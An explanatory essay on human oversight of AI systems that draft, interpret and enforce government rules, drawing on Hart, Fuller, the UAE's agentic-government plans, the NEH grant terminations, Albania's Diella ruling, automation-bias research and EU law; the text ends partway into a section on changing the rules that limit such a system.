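# Human oversight of AI-run government: when the system can change, hide or enforce its own rules

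## How AI systems come to write, interpret and enforce rules

Human oversight of AI-run government is the problem of how people can keep control of a state in which an AI system drafts the rules, interprets them in particular cases, and carries them out. A *ruling system* here means such a system, or a set of systems that share the work. No country has handed its whole government to one. So far, governments use AI for parts of this work, in a growing number of cases, and one government, the United Arab Emirates, has announced a plan to go much further.

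Attempts to automate the application of government rules are older than present-day AI. In the 1960s and 1970s the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon championed expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to the facts of a case, as tools for public administration. Thorne McCarty's TAXMAN project tried to apply this approach to American tax law, and tax agencies have spent decades automating their rule-bound work with mixed success. In 2006 the sociologist A. Aneesh gave the name *algocracy* to government in which information technology limits how far people take part in public decisions. The earlier programs applied rules that people had written, but large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, can also draft rules and argue about what they mean.

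AI systems already do some of the work of writing, interpreting and enforcing rules. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives examples from all three branches of government. In 2023, legislators in Brazil passed a law that an AI had written in full, and a Colombian judge became the first to use AI publicly in making a ruling. A year later Kevin Newsom, a United States circuit judge, began asking AI for a second opinion on the plain meaning of words in statutes. In American health care, private insurers use algorithms to approve and refuse coverage, including for people on the public Medicare programme. Schneier and Sanders do not expect full government by AI any time soon. In their examples, a legislature, a judge and an insurer each used AI for its own separate job, whereas a ruling system would combine those jobs.

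### Three tasks, usually in different hands

Writing a rule means deciding its general wording in advance. Interpreting it means deciding what that wording requires in a particular case. Enforcing it means putting that decision into effect, for example by paying or withholding money, ending a permit or imposing a fine.

An invented example shows the difference between writing, interpreting and enforcing a rule. A state pays a monthly benefit to people on low incomes and stops it in any month when their income exceeds 1,500. One AI system drafts the guidance on what counts as income, decides every case from payroll and bank data, and stops the payments. A claimant earns 1,400 a month, but her employer pays her January wages early, on 31 December, so she receives 2,800 in December. The 1,500 limit alone does not determine whether her December income was 2,800 or 1,400. She loses a month's benefit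 if the guidance counts wages when they arrive, but keeps it if the guidance counts them in the month they are for.

In an ordinary welfare state, several people deal with that question before the answer affects her bank account. Officials write the guidance, a caseworker applies it, and a tribunal that had no part in writing it can rule that the guidance misreads the statute. In the example, the system writes the guidance that answers the question, judges her case under it, and acts on the result, possibly before any person has looked at the case.

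Constitutions try to prevent that combination among people. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu made the classic argument that a judge who also makes the law has arbitrary power over people's lives, and that a judge who also commands the executive can behave like an oppressor. James Madison, defending the draft American constitution in 1788, called holding all three powers in the same hands the very definition of tyranny. Part of the argument is about abuse, but another part would hold even for well-meaning rulers. Legislators who will not decide individual cases have to put what they want into words that others can follow, and judges who did not write those words have to go by them. When the same person writes the law and judges cases under it, the text matters less, because that person can always say what it was "really" supposed to mean.

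The separation between writing, interpreting and enforcing rules has never been complete. In parliamentary systems the government usually controls the legislature, and many agencies issue regulations, rule on cases under them and collect the penalties, subject to review by the courts. So an AI system that governs would not be the first institution to combine these tasks. But an agency consists of many people, some of whom will notice a mistake, object to an instruction or talk to a journalist. A large part of the subject is how much protection those people gave and what could replace them.

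### Rules about conduct and rules about rules

The 1,500 rule sets the amount an agency pays, and a different kind of rule determines who may change that amount. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart built his account of law on this distinction in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He called rules about conduct *primary* rules and rules about rules *secondary* rules. To explain why secondary rules are needed, he imagined a community that had only primary rules. Its members could not settle doubts about what their rules were. They could not change a rule deliberately and had to wait for habits to shift. Nobody had the authority to settle disputes about whether someone had broken a rule.

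A different kind of rule remedies each defect. A *rule of recognition* sets the criteria people use to identify valid law, such as passage by parliament and printing in an official gazette. *Rules of change*, or amendment rules, give somebody the power to make and repeal rules by a set procedure. *Rules of adjudication* settle who decides disputes, and how. In the benefit example, the amendment rule might be that only parliament can alter the threshold, by a recorded vote, and the rule of adjudication might be that an independent tribunal hears appeals.

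Control over a few secondary rules matters more than control over any number of thresholds, because the secondary rules determine how errors are corrected. If the system wrongly stops a benefit at an income of 1,400, it breaches a primary rule, but people can still use the secondary rules to find the correct answer and who can restore it. If the system can rewrite the amendment rule, or the rule about who hears appeals, it could make its own breach lawful and leave the claimant with nothing to appeal to.

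In Hart's account, a rule of recognition rests on no higher law. It exists because officials, above all judges, use it as a common standard and criticise one another for departing from it. Ordinary citizens need only obey the law. If software does most of the officials' work, a case Hart had no reason to consider, it is unclear whose acceptance sustains the rule. The remaining human officials may be enough, provided they use the standard themselves and do not merely receive the software's output.

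### Fuller's eight requirements

Lon Fuller, an American contemporary of Hart, asked what a ruler has to do in order to have laws at all. In *The Morality of Law* (1964) he told the story of a king, Rex, who tries to legislate and fails in eight ways. The eight requirements are the failures turned round:

1. There must be general rules, as opposed to one decision after another.
2. The ruler must publish them.
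3. They must apply mainly to the future, not to what people have already done.
4. People must be able to understand them.
5. They must not contradict one another.
6. They must not demand the impossible.
7. They must not change so often that people cannot plan by them.
8. Officials must act as the declared rules require.

Fuller thought that most of these requirements come in degrees and that some conflict is unavoidable, but that a total failure in any one of them leaves a ruler with no legal system, rather than a bad one. Hart disagreed with his use of the word "morality". He replied that a poisoner also has principles of good workmanship, and that a government could meet all eight requirements while pursuing wicked ends. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because nothing in the list bears on whether 1,500 is a fair threshold. But the list still describes what people need if they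 are to live by rules, and a ruling system can be judged by whether it meets those needs.

The two most important requirements here are publication and the match between declared rule and official action. Fuller defended publication even though he knew that hardly anyone reads statutes, because the few who do read them guide the rest, the public can criticise only what it can see, and officials can disregard secret rules unnoticed. The last reason links publication to the match between rule and action, which is the eighth requirement and, in his view, the most complex. He said that mistaken interpretation, bribery, prejudice, indifference and stupidity, among other things, can spoil this match. An AI system does not take bribes for itself or get bored, but it can still misinterpret a rule, and someone with access to it may have motives of their own.

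### The published rule and the operative rule

Fuller wanted the text that people are told they live under (the *published rule*) to match the rule that decisions actually follow, whatever the text says (the *operative rule*).

The benefit example shows how easily the rule a system applies can differ from the published one. Let *y* be a claimant's actual income in a month, and *r* the income in the system's records. The published rule stops the benefit when *y* > 1,500, but the system cannot observe *y* and can only test whether *r* > 1,500. The two rules give the same result when the records are right, but can differ when, for example, an employer has reported a wage twice. Suppose the developers also build in a margin of 50 because payroll data often arrive late and slightly low, so the test becomes *r* > 1,450. A claimant with a correctly recorded income of 1,470 then loses her benefit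 under a rule that nobody enacted or published, while the statute is unchanged and the website guidance still gives the limit as 1,500.

This can happen without anyone intending harm, and it happens in human offices too. Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that the routines of teachers, police officers and welfare workers effectively become the policy that the public encounters. But those routines vary from one worker to another, and an investigator can ask a caseworker what she does. If a margin is written into ordinary program code, an examiner can read it. With a language model, the operative rule may not be written down anywhere, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings adjusted in training. An examiner then has to infer the rule from the model's decisions, for instance by submitting test cases with incomes of 1,440, 1,460 and 1,510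 and seeing which payments stop.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has published the fullest plans for a government of this kind. Nearly all the evidence comes from the government itself, through Cabinet statements, ministers' remarks and the state news agency, so it shows what the government intends well but is rather weak evidence of results.

The plans began with lawmaking in April 2025, when the UAE Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office. The office is to gather all federal and local laws into one database and use AI to connect them with court rulings, government procedures and public services, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. The system would track the daily effects of laws, find gaps and inconsistencies, and regularly suggest amendments. The government expected it to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 percent.

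The next month, a briefing for more than 120 officials covered enforcement as well as drafting. UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) lists "immediately enforcing the regulations and laws through direct connection to government databases" among the planned elements. Interpretation was added in a white paper that the government wrote with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC and presented at Davos in January 2026. Its central proposal is a "digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's whole body of law, which would have a role in drafting, interpretation and enforcement. According to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), the twin would propose amendments and connect to the enforcement and court systems. Users could also ask it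 which laws apply to a given situation, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*.

Officials have consistently insisted that people stay in charge. The 2025 briefing described AI as a supporting tool and left the approval and issuing of regulations to human legislators. The white paper makes humans the decision-makers "at every critical point from data to decision". Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, was the firmest, saying in UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human". These commitments are serious, but they are clearest about the writing of rules. For enforcement, the 2025 briefing promised automatic compliance and mentioned no approval step. The white paper's commitment also depends heavily on who decides which points are critical.

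In April 2026 the programme widened from law to government as a whole. WAM (2026), the state news agency, reported a plan to move half of government sectors and services to *agentic* AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Agentic AI systems carry out a series of steps on their own. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said ministers and directors general would be assessed on how readily and how fast they adopted it. This would give the officials responsible for rejecting a bad system an incentive to accept it.

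The Cabinet itself got an AI system at a meeting in September. The Cabinet AI Advisor consists of 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies and legislation, estimate their effects and recommend what to do. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026) records that ministers at the same meeting approved a second system, which uses agentic AI "to issue Cabinet decisions, within a governed framework". It is unclear how much of the issuing the AI would do. Experts from a government training programme, quoted in WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), said that the Advisor would support ministers without replacing their judgement. Even so, ministers will have AI advice on whether to approve laws that AI helped to draft, and the value of their approval will depend partly on how independent the advice is of the drafting.

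On 25 November 2026 the Cabinet approved a full strategy for agentic AI along with FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies are to build and run their agents. Two days later, 17 national and international partners joined the platform, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). The targets in WAM (2026) include the 50 percent share, training 80,000 federal employees, cutting the time government operations take by at least half, and improving the quality and accuracy of government output by 90 percent. WAM's account gives no baseline for the last figure, so it is hard to know what would count as reaching it. The wording of the main target softened from autonomous execution in April to "models supported by Agentic AI" in November, though translation may account for some of the difference.

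The systems the government has shown in operation are much more modest. It launched its first four agents in May 2026, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes them mostly as help for staff: the tax agent improves data checking, and the customer-service agent finds information for the employee who answers. By September, the project's first phase had consisted of training, surveying government services and setting priorities, with the ministries' own projects to follow, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). Mira, an assistant for the public's dealings with government, renewed passports and identity cards in demonstrations on 23 November, but The National's *UAE unveils government AI assistant called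 Mira to boost public services* (2026) gives March 2027 as its introduction date. At the same event, the industry minister said that AI had saved his department about 14,600 staff hours a year, though this figure does not show who makes the decisions.

Whether the UAE reaches its 50 percent target will depend on what it counts. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of a finance company, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the figure is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, especially simple ones in high volume. He thought fully autonomous decisions in complex areas still face problems of trust and accountability. The UAE could therefore meet the target without having anything like an AI system that governs.

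Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, gave the most specific account of oversight in October. He said that every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and that AI systems and people audit the agents continuously. In Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, he also explained where the 50 percent figure came from. Officials had mapped all government services and found that about 70 percent could tolerate some use of AI, while the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30 percent. He drew a red line at decisions that affect a person's livelihood.

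Stopping someone's benefit seems to fall clearly behind that line, so under its stated policy the UAE would not run the invented scheme. But the line comes from a minister's remark on a conference panel, and it may move. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reported him saying that it applied "especially at this point", because nobody yet knows what the technology can really do. It is also hard to say which decisions count as affecting livelihood. Work permits are among the services planned for Mira, and a foreign worker whose permit renewal fails may lose both job and residence.

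### Why governments want it

The UAE's most frequent argument for using AI in lawmaking is speed. The Cabinet's secretariat says the country's regulations have grown so large, with so many redundant and overlapping provisions, that legislators struggle to keep them up to date, while the economy and technology change faster than legislators can respond. It expects AI to shorten the legislative cycle from months to weeks. Tim O'Reilly, the American technology publisher, made a more general version of the case in 2013. He argued that laws should set goals and limits and last a long time, while the detailed regulations beneath them should be constantly revised, like a programmer's code, to reach those goals.

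Changing rules quickly helps when a rule is harmful or out of date, but it is in tension with Fuller's seventh requirement because people cannot plan around rules that keep changing. Marie Chowdhry of Pinsent Masons expects businesses to face more frequent changes under the UAE's system. One of the white paper's principles, which ranks coherence and clarity above "faster law", appears to address this problem. Rapid revision also leaves anyone outside the system less time to read a change before it takes effect.

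The second argument is consistency. A national database that exposes contradictions between statutes would serve Fuller's fifth requirement better than most parliaments do. In individual cases, a thousand caseworkers will not all treat the early December wage the same way, and whether a claimant can afford food should not depend on which caseworker she gets. Language models can give different answers to the same question, but a single system can apply one reading to everybody if its designers make it do so. If that reading is wrong, however, it is wrong for everybody in the same month. A related argument is access. In one demonstration, Mira guided a worker through a service in Tagalog, and a person who can ask about the rules in her own language may well know them better than one who has only the official gazette.

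The hope that automation will reduce corruption comes mainly from outside the United States. American plans to draft federal regulations with AI aim more for speed. Ukraine's justice ministry ran experimental auctions in 2017 to reduce corruption, using a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. Albania's government gave the same reason for naming an AI system as a minister for public tenders. An official who can grant or refuse a permit can take a bribe, and a program that decides the same cases by fixed criteria can't. If the criteria are fixed and the inputs honest, this should remove a good deal of petty bribery. It does less about corruption higher up. A caseworker in the benefit scheme can sell one favourable decision at a time, but someone who can quietly alter the definition of income can change the outcome for every claimant at once.

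## Human approval of what an AI system drafts or decides

The usual safeguard when an AI system governs is human approval, in which a person accepts, changes or rejects what the system proposes before it takes effect. The UAE's ministers promise it, and many laws elsewhere require it. It works if the person can tell a good proposal from a bad one and has the power to refuse the bad one. The finished decision may not show that either condition failed, because it carries a human signature either way.

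### Where the approver loses control

Suppose the agency in the benefit example wants guidance on wages that arrive early. An official asks the system for "guidance on claimants who receive double pay in one month". Her request already treats the early January wage as extra December income. The system returns three versions with different notice periods for claimants, but all three count wages on the day they arrive. None counts wages in the month they are for, and she may never think of that option, however carefully she compares the three.

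The draft also comes with reasons, such as simplicity and a close match with payroll data. If the official had written them herself, she might have noticed that a claimant paid a day early has no more money than one paid on time. Instead, she has to find that flaw in a finished, fluent argument. Her director, who has to sign the guidance by a deadline, sees only a one-page summary.

Adding approvers does not necessarily help. In 2023, the 35-member city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had drafted from a 49-word prompt. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) recounts that the councillor who proposed it kept its origin quiet because he expected his colleagues to refuse even to vote on it. Rabanos and Spaić argue that a text can be law even if no author had any intention behind it. That seems right as legal theory, but it also means that a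 law's validity is poor evidence that anybody thought it through.

With decisions in individual cases, the main constraint is time. Say that *n* officials each have *m* working minutes a day to approve *D* decisions. The time for each decision, in seconds, is

*t* = 60 × *n* × *m* / *D*

If ten officials each have 400 minutes a day to review 20,000 decisions, they can spend 12 seconds on each one. To discover that an employer paid January's wages on 31 December, an official has to open the payroll record, notice the date and compare it with the guidance, which might take five minutes. At five minutes a case, the ten officials can check 800 cases a day, or 4 percent of the total, and the agency would need 250 officials to check them all. If the agency instead asked the system to pick out doubtful cases for review, the system would probably miss this one, because the early wage looks like an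 ordinary high income in the data.

### The cancelled humanities grants

An American lawsuit has produced an unusually detailed record of human approval going wrong. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. Expert panels and staff first assess each grant application. By statute, the chair then decides on it after hearing from a council of private citizens. Chairs have followed the council's recommendation more than 90 percent of the time. A high rate of agreement does not in itself show that approval is empty, since in the ordinary process the chair relied on people who had read the applications.

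In March 2025 two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit for cutting spending, arrived at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) pieced together what they did from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Presidential orders had told agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff had already rated Biden-era grants by how closely they related to it. Justin Fox, one of the DOGE men, took the grants that staff had marked "not applicable" and put the short description of each into ChatGPT. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested a yes or no with a brief explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood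 the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

Almost anything could be said to relate "at all" to a term as broad as DEI. ChatGPT marked a whaling museum as DEI because it planned an "inclusive" exhibition, and an edition of ancient Roman laws because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". In hundreds of other cases, the only ground was that a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected group, as with a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black Americans in 1873. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had supplied reasons to fit the answer the repeated question seemed to imply. This is plausible, given how these models behave, but nobody tested it.

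Fox copied the explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and gave the spreadsheet to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, without telling him where they came from. McDonald objected on 1 April, writing that grants should continue wherever the stated rationale showed no DEI component, but he added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh overruled him. The day before, Fox had told him that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later admitted that this was untrue and was a tactic to hurry him. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature under them and sent them from an address outside the agency. The letters ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, while about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

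People approved these decisions at two points. Fox and Cavanaugh could have rejected any of ChatGPT's answers, but the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with an answer. McDonald disagreed with some of them but in practice had no power to act on his disagreement. A rule that required only human sign-off would have counted both approvals as oversight.

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. She replied that officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers wholesale. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) quotes her ruling that the classifications "are the Government's own for constitutional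 purposes". The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that she permanently barred the government from giving the terminations any effect. The American Historical Association (2026), one of the plaintiffs, stressed her finding that they were "without legal effect".

The ruling comes from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it. But its reasoning is hard to reject, because the opposite rule would let any agency use software to do what the constitution forbids it to do directly. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, also points out that the exchange with ChatGPT made the discrimination unusually easy to prove, because the question and answers were in writing. The exchange came to light only because McMahon rejected the government's initial file of 27 documents, which did not mention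 AI. After her order, the government produced about 3,700 more.

Many of the grants would probably have been cancelled without ChatGPT. Before the first meeting, Fox had already sorted grants by keyword under headings such as "Craziest Grants", and McDonald testified that the aim was a "clean slate". But two men in their twenties with no background in the humanities would have struggled to write a thousand reasons in three weeks on their own, and those reasons made a list of targets look like the result of a review.

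### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's Constitutional Court took a similar view of responsibility in a case about Diella, the AI system to which the government gave the title of minister for public tenders. In September 2025 a presidential decree made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running this "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the court to strike down that provision and a related one in the decree appointing the prime minister, arguing that the president had invented a ministerial structure the constitution does not allow. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and announced the decision and its reasons on 9 November, according to Lajmi.net's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

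The grounds were largely procedural. According to Radio Nacional (2026), the judges found that the provisions addressed only the prime minister and laid down no general rule, so the court could not examine them in the kind of proceeding the deputies had brought. The deputies also had no standing to complain that the president had intruded on the powers of other institutions, because they had not identified any power of their own at stake. On the claim that Diella did not meet the constitutional criteria for a minister, the court held that the decrees had not made it one. It described Diella as an AI platform that officials use to process procurement data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently.

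So the court did not decide whether a president may attach such a role to the prime minister's post. The case also did not involve a tender, so the court had no reason to say how closely an official must check Diella's output before relying on it. Describing the platform as an instrument leaves that question open, because if software can never legally be the decision-maker, some official always is, even one who accepts every result without reading it.

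The court did set out general principles. Technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the constitution and statutes give to public bodies. Institutions need a clear and foreseeable legal basis to use it in exercising public power, especially where the results may affect people's rights. They must guarantee human oversight, data protection, security and protection against algorithmic bias, and must be able to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated its data. The body or official to whom the law gave the power remains responsible. Because the judges stated these principles while dismissing the case, it is uncertain how much weight they will carry when someone challenges an actual decision.

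Three judges disagreed with the majority, one of them only on its reasoning. That judge thought the individual character of the provisions was enough to settle the case, and that the majority had also examined questions the deputies never raised, which might stop others from bringing them later. Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

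### The Chancellor Trap

Rulings like these establish who answers for a decision, but they don't explain why people who are free to refuse a draft so often sign it. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) offers an explanation from the history of imperial China. It distinguishes *auctoritas*, the formal right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern. A ruler can keep all of the *auctoritas* while the *potestas* passes to whoever chooses which papers reach the ruler and drafts the replies.

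The closest parallel is the Ming dynasty. In 1380 its founder abolished the office of chancellor to hold all executive power himself, which left him with far more paperwork than he could handle. The court came to rely on a Grand Secretariat, whose members attached a slip with a suggested reply to each incoming document. Only the emperor could approve the reply in red ink or write a different one. Niu argues that the suggested reply in effect became the decision, because approving it took a brushstroke while rejecting it meant working out the matter from scratch.

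An AI draft has the same advantage, and its polish makes errors harder to spot. Niu adds that an official who wrongly overrules the system has to answer for ignoring an advanced tool, while one who wrongly follows it can point to the tool's reliability. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the human position in such arrangements a "moral crumple zone", in which the person absorbs the blame for an outcome they hardly controlled.

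The argument about cost is persuasive, but Ming history only partly fits the analogy. Ming emperors did overrule their secretaries when they cared enough. The Jiajing emperor fought his senior grand secretary for three years over the ritual status of his dead father, and won. The Wanli emperor left so many documents unanswered that government posts stood empty, and a draft had little effect if he ignored it. The secretaries also had rivals, including censors who could denounce them and palace eunuchs who often wrote the emperor's red-ink decisions themselves. This suggests that drafting power is greatest over routine business in which the ruler has no strong interest, and that it shrinks when someone else at court has a reason to object. Most of a welfare agency's work is routine, and an AI system in government has no such rivals unless someone deliberately sets them up.

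Niu also runs a statistical test on data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. In years after a country's online public services had improved, a public database was less likely to contain any AI incident from that country. Niu reads this as a sign that smooth administration may hide failures. The main estimate uses 80 observations and is statistically significant only at the weakest conventional level, and a second version uses just six countries. Niu concedes that the pattern would look the same if those countries were safer. The data don't measure drafting or approval, so the claim about drafts still depends on the history and on psychology.

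### How well people check machines

Psychologists have studied *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, since well before language models. In a simulated flight task in 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people followed a computer's advice even when their other instruments contradicted it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review describes a related problem, complacency, in which people watch a system less closely because it is usually right. This can be a reasonable way to divide attention, but it makes people more likely to miss the system's rare errors.

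A more recent experiment suggests that better systems can make this worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) gave professional recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), however, ran experiments in the Netherlands, one with civil servants, and found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one of the experiments, participants were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. So people may not defer to machines any more than they defer to other people. This is only mildly reassuring, because an approver who trusts software as much as a colleague will still pass most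 of its mistakes, and a ruling system can produce many more proposals than a colleague can.

In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what those policies expect of them. He also thought the policies do some harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a flawed system and shifts blame onto the staff who operate it. He proposed that an agency should have to show that an algorithm suits the task and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that case before the agency could use the system. For the ten officials with 12 seconds a case, this would mean a trial with planted errors before the scheme began, to see how many they caught.

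### Drafting federal regulations with Gemini

Most of these experiments concern decisions about individual cases, but the US Department of Transportation has been preparing to use AI to write general rules. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from internal records and interviews with six staff members, that the department planned to draft them with a version of Google's Gemini model. The department's rules cover areas such as aircraft safety, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. According to meeting notes, its top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft.

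At a demonstration for more than 100 employees, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. He had it produce a proposed rule on the spot, but one employee recalled that the text of the regulation itself was missing. Staff came away with the impression that their future job would be to proofread. The department had reportedly already used AI to draft one unpublished aviation rule. It is less clear how far the plan went beyond that. One federal technology official dismissed the department's claim to be leading the government in this as "very much a marketing thing".

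American law makes it harder to sign such drafts unread. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *State Farm* (1983), a case about car safety, the Supreme Court took this to mean that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its choice. Under this duty of reasoned decision-making, a rule fails if, for example, the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

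Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that an agency's duty to deliberate requires real human involvement. Courts already expect agencies that rely on a mathematical model to explain its assumptions and defend its results, and the same should apply to a language model, including how officials prompted it and checked its output. Agencies must also consider public comments on a proposed rule. DOGE had suggested 12 minutes of human review for each AI-generated proposal to repeal a rule, and a hundredth of a second for each comment, or under two minutes for 10,000 comments. Ascher and Lewis conclude that an agency working this way has given up its duty to deliberate. They quote an appeal court's older principle that "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision remains with the agency rather than the computer".

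They call their analysis provisional and admit that agencies may never go as far as DOGE proposed. The duty is also hard to enforce in practice, because judges mostly examine the reasons an agency gives, and language models are good at producing reasons that look adequate. A court may never learn that no official thought about those reasons unless the agency has to disclose how it used AI or someone sues and obtains the internal files, as the humanities scholars did.

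### What European law asks of the approver

European law deals more directly with the risk that a human signature hides an automated decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for governments, because it allows a parliament to permit automated welfare decisions. Where no exception applies, the word "solely" seems to let an agency avoid the rule by having a person click "approve" at the end of the process.

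The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score, and the agency argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On SCHUFA's reading, nobody would have been answerable under the article, because the agency made no decision and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

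By the same reasoning, a benefit system's recommendation may count as the decision if officials nearly always follow it, even if an official signs it. However, the judgment concerned private lending, and the court did not say how strong the reliance has to be. An agency that overturns 1 percent of recommendations and one that overturns 15 percent could both claim that their officials decide for themselves. Either rate would be hard to interpret without data on how many of the recommendations were wrong.

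Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design *high-risk* systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is a sensible aim, but awareness does not give more time to an overseer who has only 12 seconds. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, the last of which McDonald lacked.

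These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The list includes systems that decide who gets public benefits, but not systems that draft legislation. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions about individuals. Neither provision therefore covers an official who approves an AI system's guidance on early wages, although that guidance may settle thousands of cases.

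### The case for AI drafting under competent review

There is still a good argument that AI can improve rules. Ascher, a critic of the American plans, gives one of the better versions in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), which compares language models to capable junior staff. The models can survey research, set out competing views, look for weak points in a draft and sort public comments. Senior officials have always signed work by subordinates who make mistakes, and agencies have ways of managing those mistakes. In the benefit example, an official who asked the system for the strongest objections to counting wages when they arrive would quite likely have learned about the claimant who received two wages in December.

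Experiments give this some support. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people made a decision, and results were clearly better in tasks where they created something, such as a text. The combination also tended to gain when people alone outperformed the AI, and to lose when the AI alone did better. Drafting by experts is about the most favourable case on both counts. Experimental writing tasks differ greatly from drafting a pipeline safety rule, but the finding suggests that approving 20,000 benefit decisions and revising one regulation are different problems. An agency can, and usually should, spend weeks on a single draft.

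Ascher argues that an agency should use only as much AI output as its staff can actually review, which in the benefit example means at most 800 decisions a day unless the agency hires more people. Ascher also says officials should not use AI where checking the answer takes as much work as finding it. A lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court case, but could hardly check a claim that it fits every relevant precedent. Reviewers should also see the prompts behind a draft. McDonald, for instance, would have learned a good deal from seeing Fox's question. These conditions would cancel much of the promised time savings, and Ascher accepts that they rule out automating most of the work on a regulation.

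They also depend on reviewers who know the subject well enough to have written the rule themselves. Ascher quotes Bridget Dooling, a scholar of administrative law, who warns that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking". Staff who only proofread may gradually lose the expertise they need to review drafts well. The Department of Transportation has already lost some of that expertise. By the time ProPublica reported on the Gemini plan, nearly 4,000 of the department's 57,000 employees had left in a year, including more than 100 lawyers.

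## Changing the rules that limit the system

Somebody has the power to repeal the rule that a person must approve an AI system's decisions. Suppose the law behind the benefit scheme bars stopping any payment until a caseworker has opened the payroll record and confirmed the income. This safeguard would protect the claimant with the early January wage, but only while it stays in force, so its security depends on the rule for amending the law.

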